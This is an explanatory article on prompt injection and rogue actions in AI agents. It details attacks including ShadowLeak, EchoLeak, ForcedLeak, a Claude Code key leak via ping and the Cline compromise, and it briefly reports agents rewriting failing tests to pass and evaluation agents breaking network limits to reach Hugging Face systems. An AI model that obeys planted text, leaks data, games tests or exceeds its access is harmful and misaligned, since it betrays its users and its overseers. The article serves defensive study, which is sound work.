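# Prompt injection and rogue actions: securing AI agents as distinct from the software they write

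## What an AI agent is and how text can hijack it

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and act on the results. Unlike a chatbot without tools, which only writes replies, an agent can search a mailbox, edit files, fill in a web form or run commands on a computer, using the access of the person or organisation it works for. That access creates two security problems. The first is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model depart from what its user, or the operator who deployed it, asked for. Anyone whose words reach the agent can attempt it. The second is rogue actions, which are things the agent does that its user or operator did not authorise and would not approve, whether or not an attacker caused them.

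*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes agents as hybrids of AI models and conventional software. Besides the model, a typical agent has a memory, an environment it works in, such as a browser or a programmer's file system, and tools for dealing with that environment. Some tools only retrieve information, such as web search, while others change things, such as by sending an email or running a command. Programmers largely fix the order of a conventional program's steps in advance, but an agent's model can choose the next step as it works, based on whatever text it has received so far.

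### The agent loop

The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, is ordinary software that feeds the model text, carries out its requests and enforces limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains in detail how the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this.

Suppose a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the software. The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions for the model, a list of available tools with plain-language descriptions, a list of folders the agent may change, any standing instructions from the user, and a note of the current folder. The user's request comes last. Each message has a role. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. A server then turns the prompt into a single sequence of tokens, the numbers that stand for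 fragments of text.

The model continues the sequence with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. Here the first tool call might be a command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the request and the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message instead of a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

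Bolin notes that each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, which saves computation. It also means that a passage the agent read at the third step is still in the prompt at the fortieth. The passage stays there until the conversation nears the limit of the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once, and the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version. The README is part of the same sequence of text as the user's request, a little way below it, even if a stranger wrote the file.

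Many of an agent's tools come from third parties, and the common standard for connecting them is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). A year later, the company donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with Block and OpenAI (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*). An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a weather lookup or a search of a company's documents. The harness adds those tools to the list the model sees and passes calls on to the server.

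At the time of the donation, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had 10,000 active servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of its developer kits, by its maintainers' count (Model Context Protocol, 2025). ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the standard. By August 2026, MCP tool calls through OpenAI had reached 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

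Each connected server adds outside text to the prompt. This includes the results of its tools and the tools' names and descriptions, which the server's owner writes and can change mid-conversation. Attackers can plant instructions in a description as well as in a result, a technique that Kim and colleagues list as tool poisoning. A harness also doesn't necessarily confine what a connected tool does. The sandbox in Codex, an isolated environment that restricts access to files and the network, applies only to Codex's own command-line tool, so MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

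### Orders and reading matter in one channel

The weakness that prompt injection exploits is older than agents. In September 2022, developers were building applications on GPT-3, an OpenAI model, by joining a fixed instruction, such as a request to translate what follows into French, to whatever the user typed. Riley Goodside, a data scientist, got GPT-3 to ignore the instruction and write a phrase of Goodside's choosing by typing a request to do so. A day later, Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection.

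SQL is the language in which programs query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's username straight into a query, a visitor can enter a "username" that contains a command to delete a table, and the database will run it. Programmers reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Willison hoped language models could similarly have one input for instructions and another for the material to work on. By April 2023 he had concluded that this was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current architecture. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the reason is that a model only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, and at that level there is no distinction between instructions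 and data.

Modern models do have labels for their input. Tags in the token sequence mark which text came from the system, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give each source its proper weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much those tags affect a model's internal activations. They took passages of web text that contained no instructions, wrapped a copy of each passage in each of five role tags, and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the activations. Because the passages were identical under every tag, the classifier could learn only from the tags' effects on the activations.

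They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening. It gave passages from the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning when they were correctly tagged, and 83% when they had no tags. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, those passages still averaged 85% for reasoning and only 2% for user text, so writing style affected the result more than the tags did. The same thing happened with text written in a user's style but tagged as tool output, which is what an agent encounters when it reads a planted web page. In one model, the classifier gave such text an 88% probability of being the user's and 9% of being a tool's.

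Attacks tend to succeed more often when this kind of confusion is greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues found a success rate of 2% where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Models often resist such attacks. When the same researchers hid a fake user command in a web page, most of the models they tested obeyed it in at most 2% of cases, though gpt-oss-20b obeyed it in 26%. A model may refuse because it detects that the command came from a web page, in which case it should ignore any command from there, however unfamiliar. Or it may refuse because the command resembles attacks from its training, in which case a new phrasing can get through. Ye and colleagues think the evidence favours the second explanation. If they are right, the tags and the training make a model less likely to obey planted text, but nothing in the sequence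 prevents it from doing so.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the application, as Goodside did with his translation trick. Another case followed within days, when a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and users got it to post threats and nonsense. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the security company Preamble had found the flaw earlier and reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection".

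In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker leaves instructions where somebody else's model will fetch them, such as on a web page, in an email, in a code repository or inside an image, without ever touching the application itself. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea in February of that year, when companies were starting to connect chatbots to search engines and email. The researchers tried the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on the page influenced the model even when the user couldn't see them. The researchers argued that when a model has tools, processing retrieved text is comparable to running code of unknown origin.

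Indirect injection is the greater worry for agents because many of them mostly fetch other people's text. It also takes little skill. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate for interview. Attackers have since used injections to reach private code repositories and other targets that Kim and colleagues list.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its safety rules, for example to get instructions for making a drug. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling this "prompt injection". Under his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model, and only prompt injection requires a developer's trusted text to be joined to untrusted text from somebody else.

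Companies still use the term "prompt injection" differently, so their figures for it may measure different things. Google's *Risks*, a list of threats to AI systems, counts jailbreaks as one type of prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses the term for instructions in external content, which excludes direct prompt injection.

A request for a drug recipe is objectionable whoever makes it, so a model can learn to refuse it from the content alone. Forwarding a document or opening a link is usually harmless, but becomes harmful when the wrong person has asked for it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore does little against an attacker whose request looks like office work.

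### An attack by email

OpenAI describes an attack of this sort that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that works through many sources unattended and writes a report. Deep Research could read a user's Gmail account if the user connected it.

The attacker's email looked like a colleague's follow-up on a company restructuring. It listed routine tasks, such as finishing job descriptions and checking budgets with the finance department. One item concerned an employee's name and address, which were supposedly in another message in the recipient's inbox. Further down, the attacker told the recipient's AI assistant that it had permission to handle such records and directed it to submit the details to a supposed compliance system, at a web address that led to the attacker's server.

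The attack began only when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might be relevant to a new employee process. The harness fetched the messages, which put the attacker's text in the context window. The model then called its tools to find the name and address, much as it might have for an honest report on the same subject. It then called the browsing tool to open the attacker's URL, with the personal details written into the URL itself. A server receives the URL of the page a visitor requests, so that single request delivered the data.

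The user had no link to click and was not asked to confirm anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* adds that the request went out from OpenAI's own cloud, where security software on the user's computer or the employer's network could not detect it. The security firm Radware, which found the flaw and named it ShadowLeak, reported it in June 2025. OpenAI had fixed it by August and marked it as resolved in early September.

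OpenAI reports that the email worked 50% of the time when the user made that particular request. Radware's researchers reached 100% after much trial and error with the wording. The two figures are compatible because the outcome depends on how the attacker words the email and what the user asks for.

The attacker stole no password and exploited no bug in the mail program, and each tool worked as designed. In OpenAI's analysis, such an attack needs both a source and a sink. The source is a place where an outsider's text gets in, here the inbox. The sink is a capability that becomes dangerous when that text steers it, here the power to open any web address. OpenAI also likens the more effective recent injections to social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories.

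### Rogue actions

ChatGPT's request to the attacker's server was a rogue action. The term comes from *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025), which defines rogue actions as "unintended, harmful, or policy-violating agent behaviors" and lists them as one of the two main risks of agents, alongside the disclosure of sensitive data. The two risks overlap, as in the email attack. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for security staff, ties the term more closely to the user by defining a rogue action as an operation out of line with the user's intent.

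Either an attacker's text or the agent's own choice can cause such actions. In an example from Díaz and colleagues, a user who knows two Mikes tells an agent to email Mike about a project, and the agent sends confidential information to the wrong one. An agent may also misread the buttons on a complicated website and buy something by accident. Google's *Focus on Agents* classifies these cases as "accidental" rogue actions and attributes them to mistakes in planning, reasoning or sensing the environment. "Accidental" fits these cases better than it fits an agent that understands what a forbidden step does and takes it because it helps to finish the job.

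A filter that searches incoming text for planted instructions can't stop a rogue action that no planted instruction caused. Limits on the agent's powers apply whatever the cause, and Díaz and colleagues observe that the possible damage grows with the tools and permissions an agent has. If an agent can only draft emails and the user has to send them, the user has a chance to notice that a draft is addressed to the wrong Mike or to an attacker.

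It can be hard to tell afterward whether an agent malfunctioned or was attacked. Google describes an attack in which an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation makes the agent open the front door when the user later says some unrelated word. This would look like a malfunction to the household. Only a record of everything the agent had read, going back to the invitation, would reveal the attack.

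## Why securing an agent is a different job from securing its code

When an agent writes code, its user receives a set of changed files, and software teams have long had ways to check files before running them. Agents often write vulnerable code, so these checks are necessary. But they cover only what the agent hands over, so passing them does not show that the agent itself is secure. In the email attack on Deep Research, the agent handed over no software, so a code check would have had nothing to examine.

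### How software teams check code

A human reviewer reads the change. Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Static analysis tools, such as CodeQL, search source code for dangerous patterns without running it. One such pattern is code that passes a visitor's text into a database command. A dependency audit checks the program's outside packages against lists of known vulnerabilities.

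OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation, describes several ways agents make these checks less reliable in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*. Models suggest packages that don't exist, and attackers publish malicious code under the invented names. Models also recommend package versions that were current when their training data was collected but now have known flaws. Some agents make a failing test suite pass by deleting the failing test or rewriting it to expect the wrong result, so tests from the agent that wrote the code are weak evidence. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes a study in which the static analyser CodeQL, used alone, missed more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code.

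The strictest check on code is formal verification, a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification, which states in a formal language what the program must do. The proof covers every possible input, not just the ones somebody tested. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that AI makes such proofs more valuable. An attacker who has tampered with a model's training data could study a project's tests and plant a bug that evades them, and human reviewers can't reliably spot a deliberately subtle flaw.

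A proof that a program is correct still depends on the specification and on the software that runs the program. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography firm, examined libcrux, a library of formally verified encryption code. It found two errors in the mathematical specification of one algorithm, and another in a proof that the documentation described as complete. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer fed malformed inputs to a verified file-compression program and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs rely on.

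### How often AI-written code is vulnerable

Published rates range from about 3% to nearly 80%, mostly because the studies measure different things. For its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, gave 11 new models 80 coding tasks without mentioning security. Across the more than 100 models it has tested to date, 56% of results passed its security checks on average, and the best new model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. The company's announcement, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), gives pass rates of 63% for Python and 30% for Java. The models were tested without the tools that let an agent run and revise its work.

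Agents do no better on harder tasks. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 186 feature requests from real projects, each for a feature that a human programmer had once implemented with a vulnerability. The best agent, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the requests, but its code was both working and secure for only 11.8%. Nearly 80% of its working solutions were therefore vulnerable.

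*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer agents on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. Each vulnerability yielded three tasks: filling in the affected functions, writing the affected files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions described only what the software should do. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and replayed a known attack against the running program. The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best result for code that was both working and secure was only 25.1%, by Claude Fable 5.

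Both sets of tasks come from places where human programmers had already made a serious mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured the hardest public cases, so the results can't show that agents are worse than people. The rate for everyday code is probably lower. The agents also received no security requirements, and *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) points out that a low score therefore does not measure only what a model can do. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by about one point.

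The share of attempts that were both working and secure depended heavily on the type of weakness. Pooled across the six agents, it was 34.3% for memory errors, which a programmer can usually prevent with a check beside the vulnerable line, and 0.7% for revealing data to the wrong person. To prevent such a leak, an agent has to know who may see what, which the instructions did not include and a static analysis tool can't work out from the code.

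The lowest figures come from code in actual use. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five commercial agents and from people working on the same public projects. Among the 8,933 with analysable code, 2.9% of the agents' requests contained a suspicious pattern, compared with 4.6% of the humans'. This is good evidence that agents were not adding many obvious mistakes, such as passwords written into the code, to popular projects. But the method only matched text patterns in added lines, so the result is weak evidence about access rules and other subtle flaws. The data also ends in July 2025, and people may have given agents the easier jobs.

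The existing code in a project also affects how secure an agent's new code is. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task was set in two versions of the project, one where similar existing code was secure and one where it was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the target vulnerability in 91% of attempts in the secure version and 42% in the insecure one. Across five models, the average gap was 35.4 percentage points. Warning the agents not to copy existing bugs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

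When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so even review by the same model is useful. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) cautions that a reviewer built on the same model may share the author's blind spots. Results from Wu and colleagues suggest using a different model for review. Of their 450 tasks, 198 were solved securely by at least one of six agents, while the best single agent solved 113 securely.

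### What the checks leave out

All of these methods examine code that stays the same during inspection, and people can refuse to release it if they find a flaw. An agent acts on text that nobody could list in advance, often with live credentials, and some of its actions take effect immediately.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents, concludes that code review, static analysis and ordinary testing cannot verify an agent's behaviour, mainly because an agent may act correctly in testing and differently in use. Randomness is one cause, but even a model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would receive prompts that nobody had tested, and an attacker could write some of them.

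A coding agent can cause harm that doesn't involve the code it delivers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, describes such a leak from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An attacker hid instructions in a code file that Claude Code read. The instructions were to open the developer's `.env` file, where programmers commonly keep secrets such as API keys, which are passwords that one program uses to reach another. Claude Code was then to leak the secret by running `ping`, a command that checks whether a computer is reachable, on a web address containing the secret.

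Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had exempted `ping`. Before `ping` can contact an address, the computer has to look it up on a server that the address's owner controls, so the attacker could read the key from the lookup. The agent doesn't have to change the project for this to happen, and the attacker can have the key before the developer has any code to review. Rejecting the agent's work afterwards would not undo the leak. The developer would have to find out about it and then cancel the key.

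### Four combinations of code and agent

Whether the code is sound is a separate question from whether the agent is faithful. In the table, a faithful agent is doing its user's task, and a hijacked agent is following instructions planted by an attacker.

| | Faithful agent | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound code** | Asked for a tool that imports archives, the agent writes one that refuses to put files outside the chosen folder. It does nothing else. | The agent fixes a bug flawlessly. While working, it obeys a hidden comment, reads an API key and sends it to an attacker. |
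| **Flawed code** | The agent writes an import tool that works on ordinary files but lets a specially made file create dangerous objects inside the program. | Asked to fix a reported bug, the agent obeys instructions hidden in the report and adds an installation script that downloads the attacker's program. |

The faithful agent's flawed import tool is a real example from Wu and colleagues. Kimi-K3 had to write software that read files in YAML, a text format for structured data. It used a library's default loader, which lets the file specify which kinds of object to create. The agent wrote 33 checks and used them to find and fix a bug. Its software then passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same library's safe loader and passed. A reviewer who knew the library could have caught the mistake before anyone used the program,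 which is what code checks are for.

The bug fix's code is sound, so review, static analysis and even a complete formal proof would all correctly approve it, and the leak would still happen. A control on the agent, such as keeping the key out of its reach or blocking its connections to unknown addresses, could have prevented the leak.

A code check might catch the malicious installation script, and the team could then reject it. But they would still not know what else the agent had done during that session, or whether the next agent could still read the bug report. The agent that faithfully produced a sound import tool also needs to be secured, because its good result is evidence about only one session, and it may read a different file tomorrow.

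A faithful agent can also cause harm through its actions. In a 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents pursuing evaluation tasks, with no outside attacker directing them, got around network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### Where the two jobs meet

A hijacked coding agent can attack through the code it writes. OWASP highlights files that run automatically, such as package installation scripts and the workflows that build and release software. A malicious line in one of them may run on a build server that holds the organisation's secrets, before anybody uses the finished program. Reviewers are likely to miss it because they concentrate on the change they asked for, and agents routinely alter other files too. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends treating agent-generated software as possibly compromised until independent evidence shows otherwise.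 This is stricter than an ordinary review of a colleague's work because the reviewer has to look for deliberate concealment as well as mistakes.

Some of the files an agent writes also become instructions for later agents. Coding tools load standing guidance from files such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which are stored beside the code. An attacker who gets one malicious sentence into such a file, through a pull request or a hijacked agent, can influence every later session that loads it. Tools that look for vulnerable code aren't designed to flag a sentence of English. OWASP therefore advises teams to require explicit approval for any change to these files, so that code review also helps protect the agent.

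Ordinary source code can influence an agent in a similar way without containing any instruction. Sun and colleagues studied vulnerabilities already present in projects, but they note that an attacker could plant insecure examples for agents to copy. A filter that looks for commands addressed to the model would miss these examples.

An agent may also run code that no one has reviewed. For example, it may write a short script to convert some data, run it within seconds and delete it. If the agent can edit a project's tests, permission to run them can amount to permission to run anything. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes a related problem in experiments where agents hunt for vulnerabilities. The agents write many programs to probe a system and may find a weakness that their own code introduced. Teams can scan such temporary code automatically, but a scanner will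 miss some flaws, so the environment has to limit what the code can do.

The harness is itself software, so it needs the same security work as any other code. Before version 0.2.22, mcp-framework, a toolkit for building MCP servers, did not limit how much memory an incoming request could use. Anyone who could reach a server built with it could crash that server without logging in. The attack did not involve prompt injection, and the fix was to update the package. Such bugs matter even more in a harness because it enforces the limits on the agent. If the code that checks folder names is wrong, for example, the agent may be able to read a forbidden folder.

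### The argument that it is all ordinary security

For decades, operating systems have run unverified programs, giving each one limited access and checking its requests, whatever its code contains. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that engineers should likewise treat a language model as an untrusted component. Separate software, called a reference monitor, would check every action the model requests against a written policy and allow or refuse it, regardless of why the model requested it. The paper examines eleven real attacks on agents and traces each to the neglect of familiar principles. In the `ping` case, Claude Code had more commands available than the task needed, and nothing stopped secret data from flowing to an unknown destination.

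This is a strong argument about methods, and most of the defences that work best on agents come from older fields. But it doesn't reduce securing an agent to checking its code, since operating systems confine programs in case their code is bad.

The harder part is writing the policy. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can accept or refuse them. An agent's purpose depends on what the user asks for, and may change several times in an afternoon. The policy might be "do not share sensitive data", but a reference monitor works with commands and web requests, and what counts as sensitive depends on the situation. A second language model could make that judgement, but an attacker could try to fool that model too. The paper lists turning such policies into enforceable rules as an open problem. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*,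 a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly says that conventional controls suit the agent's environment and tools, while the model and harness can fail in ways that are hard to predict.

Another version of the argument is that an agent's behaviour can be written as a program and then checked. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer proposes that the model write out its whole plan as a small program before it carries out any step. If a user asks for a summary of their emails, the plan would be to fetch the messages, summarise them and return the summary. A checker then looks for forbidden paths, such as one from the fetched messages to an email addressed outside the company. CodeQL can do this, as it can for any other program. Instructions inside an email arrive too late to add a step, because the plan is already complete. Instructions in a tool's description could affect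 the plan, but the checker would reject the forbidden path.

The argument holds for tasks like this one, and CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and elsewhere, builds on a similar separation of plan and data. This separation works less well when the agent can't know its next step until it has read something. An agent asked to find out why a server keeps crashing, for example, has to follow the evidence. It can replan after each discovery, but then text from the server's logs may influence the new plan.

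Checking a plan also can't catch a mistake that the specification doesn't rule out. Meijer gives the example of a user who wants to delete two files, `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The model writes a plan that deletes every text file in the folder. If the specification requires only that the two files be gone afterwards, the plan passes. The specification also has to require that all other files remain, which is so obvious to people that they may not think to write it down.

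Language models are unreliable at writing such specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of specifying, checking and enforcing rules for agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. A proof based on a wrong translation gives false assurance, even if the proof itself is valid.

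Enforcing the rules can also leave an agent unable to do its job. In one study in the review, of simulated customer transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low, and this result comes from a single study, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. A newer system, *Soteria* (2026), is designed to help agents complete more tasks by giving them a verified plan to return to when the monitor blocks a step, though a language model still drafts the system's formal rules from the written policy.

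### What a proof can promise about an agent

Nobody can currently prove that a language model will always choose well. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) instead prove that the harness enforces a safety policy at every step, for every possible sequence of model actions. Their proof allows the model to return any action the harness accepts, including the worst one. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′), where s is the system's state before a step, a is the model's action, e is the resulting event in the outside world, and s′ is the state afterwards. If the model requests something forbidden, the harness produces an event with no outside effect.

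The proof first shows that a simplified description of the harness obeys the policy whatever the model does. It then shows that the real harness starts in a matching state and that each of its steps matches a step in the simplified one in a way that preserves safety, so the guarantee covers the whole run. Moon and Varshney carried this out for PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, using the verification language Dafny. The result would still hold if someone replaced the model with a more capable or malicious one.

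The guarantee applies only if every effect the agent has on the outside world passes through the interface that the proof describes. It doesn't cover bugs in the operating system or the language runtime, such as the memory error in Lean, or the content of permitted messages. A proof could show that an agent emails only people on an approved list, but not that what it tells them is true.

The largest gap is the policy itself, which can permit an attack. Even if Claude Code's developers had correctly proved that it would never run a command outside its approved list without asking, the attacker would still have received the key, because `ping` was on the list.

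## Prompt injection attacks on agents in use

Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot and many other products. Criminals have also begun planting instructions for agents, but few victims have been confirmed. A demonstration proves that an attack can work on a real product, but other people may never have tried it. Counts of malicious web pages measure attempts, whether or not they succeed.

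### How hostile text reaches an agent

Any text an outsider can write or alter may carry an injection. The table lists the main channels. All the examples except the Cline case come from *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 36 attacks and studies.

| Channel | How an attacker uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Publishes a page, comments on someone else's or buys an advertisement | Bing Chat, 2023 |
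| Email and calendar invitations | Sends one to the user | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 |
| Shared documents and web forms | Shares a file or submits an enquiry | Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 |
| Repository files and issues | Proposes a change or reports a bug | Cline, 2026 |
| Tool descriptions and results | Runs a malicious MCP server | Theft of conversations from agents using MCP, 2025 |
| Stored memory | Gets the agent to save an instruction for later sessions | ChatGPT, 2024 |
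| Skill files, which teach an agent how to do a task | Offers one for download | Claude Cowork, 2026 |
| Images and audio | Puts written or spoken instructions in them | GPT-4V, 2023 |
| Links | Puts instructions in the web address itself | Microsoft Copilot, 2026 |
| Other agents | Hijacks one agent whose output another reads | Multi-agent systems, 2024 |

Most of these channels are deliberately open to strangers. People have email addresses so that others can write to them, and public software projects invite anyone to report a bug. Calendars are easy to overlook, but Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* shows a malicious invitation that appeared in the recipient's calendar before they had accepted it. An agent summarising the week's meetings would read it there. An attacker usually has to get in through another channel before reaching an agent's memory.

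Attackers can hide their text from people by making it white on a white background or placing it outside the visible part of a page. But Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that plain visible text was the most common way of placing injections on web pages, at 37.8%.

### Stealing data through office assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, can read an employee's emails and any files the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal this information by sending the employee an email. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in their paper *EchoLeak*.

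The email contained only text. It sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question about company business. Copilot searched for relevant material and added the attacker's email to the prompt along with confidential documents. The email's instructions led the model to include an image in its answer, with confidential details written into the image's web address. The employee's program automatically requested the image when it displayed the answer, sending the details to the attacker's server.

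The attack got past three Microsoft safeguards. A classifier, a model trained to recognise injections, checked incoming text but missed the email because it was worded like a request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only one of the ways to write a link. The program also loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those domains belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it, so the researchers sent their request through that service.

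Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to steal data from an AI product in use, but Brodt and colleagues list earlier demonstrations of data theft from Bing Chat in 2023 and Slack's AI assistant in 2024.

An approved list also failed in ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce. The attacker submitted text through a web form for sales enquiries, and an agent that later read it could leak customer records. The agent could send data only to approved domains, but the registration of one had expired, and anyone could buy it for $5. In both attacks, as in the `ping` leak from Claude Code, the data left by a route that the defenders had allowed.

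When an assistant runs on its vendor's servers, the vendor can repair it for everyone at once, but customers have to wait for the fix. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak and eight months to fix CoSnitch, a group of flaws in the consumer version of Copilot that researchers reported in December 2025. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft released the CoSnitch patches on August 18, 2026, and that the researchers found no sign of exploitation.

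### Taking over coding agents

Coding agents are attractive targets because they can run commands and often have access to passwords and keys. They account for seven of the 21 incidents from 2025 and January 2026 that Brodt and colleagues examined. One was CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot made public in August 2025. Text in source code, a bug report or a web page could make the agent bypass its controls and run an attacker's commands. In another demonstration that month, the security firm Trail of Bits used a GitHub issue to make Copilot add a backdoor that could pass human code review.

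The attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, went beyond a demonstration. Cline's maintainers used a Claude-powered bot to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on GitHub. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, any GitHub user could start the bot by opening an issue, and the bot could run commands and edit files. It also shared a build cache, a store of reusable files, with the automated job that published new versions of Cline. An attacker who hijacked the bot through an issue's title could therefore tamper with files used by the publishing job, which held the credentials for releasing Cline.

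Security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed this weakness on February 9, 2026. On February 17, somebody used a valid Cline credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline on npm, the registry for JavaScript packages. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the computer. The package stayed up for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected may be lower, since automated systems also download packages.

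OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, Rizwan reports that the package contained no malicious code. Cline released a clean version and revoked the credential the same day. The attacker's identity and motive remain unknown. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) finds the evidence more consistent with a security researcher's demonstration than with a criminal campaign. Even a demonstration would not have been harmless, because the attacker could have used the same access to deliver malware to the same computers.

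Most accounts assume that the attacker obtained the credential through the bot, but SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. The bot was dangerous either way, because it could run commands, which sorting bug reports does not require, and because a job that reads strangers' text should not share files with one that publishes software. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* dates the theft to January 27, almost two weeks before Khan's disclosure. If that date is right, the attacker already had the credential when the bot was repaired in February, and only cancelling the credential would have stopped the attack.

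### Attacks that don't need to fool the model

Some attacks on agents exploit the harness rather than the model, so they would work even if the model never obeyed planted text. In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes one by Manifold Security against Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work in the user's browser. The extension had nine built-in tasks that the user started with a click, but it didn't check that the click was real. Another extension in the same browser could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had switched on the "Act without asking" mode, this happened silently.

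In this attack, Claude followed its developer's own instructions. The failure was in identifying who had given the order, which is also the problem in prompt injection, but here ordinary software could have checked who gave it.

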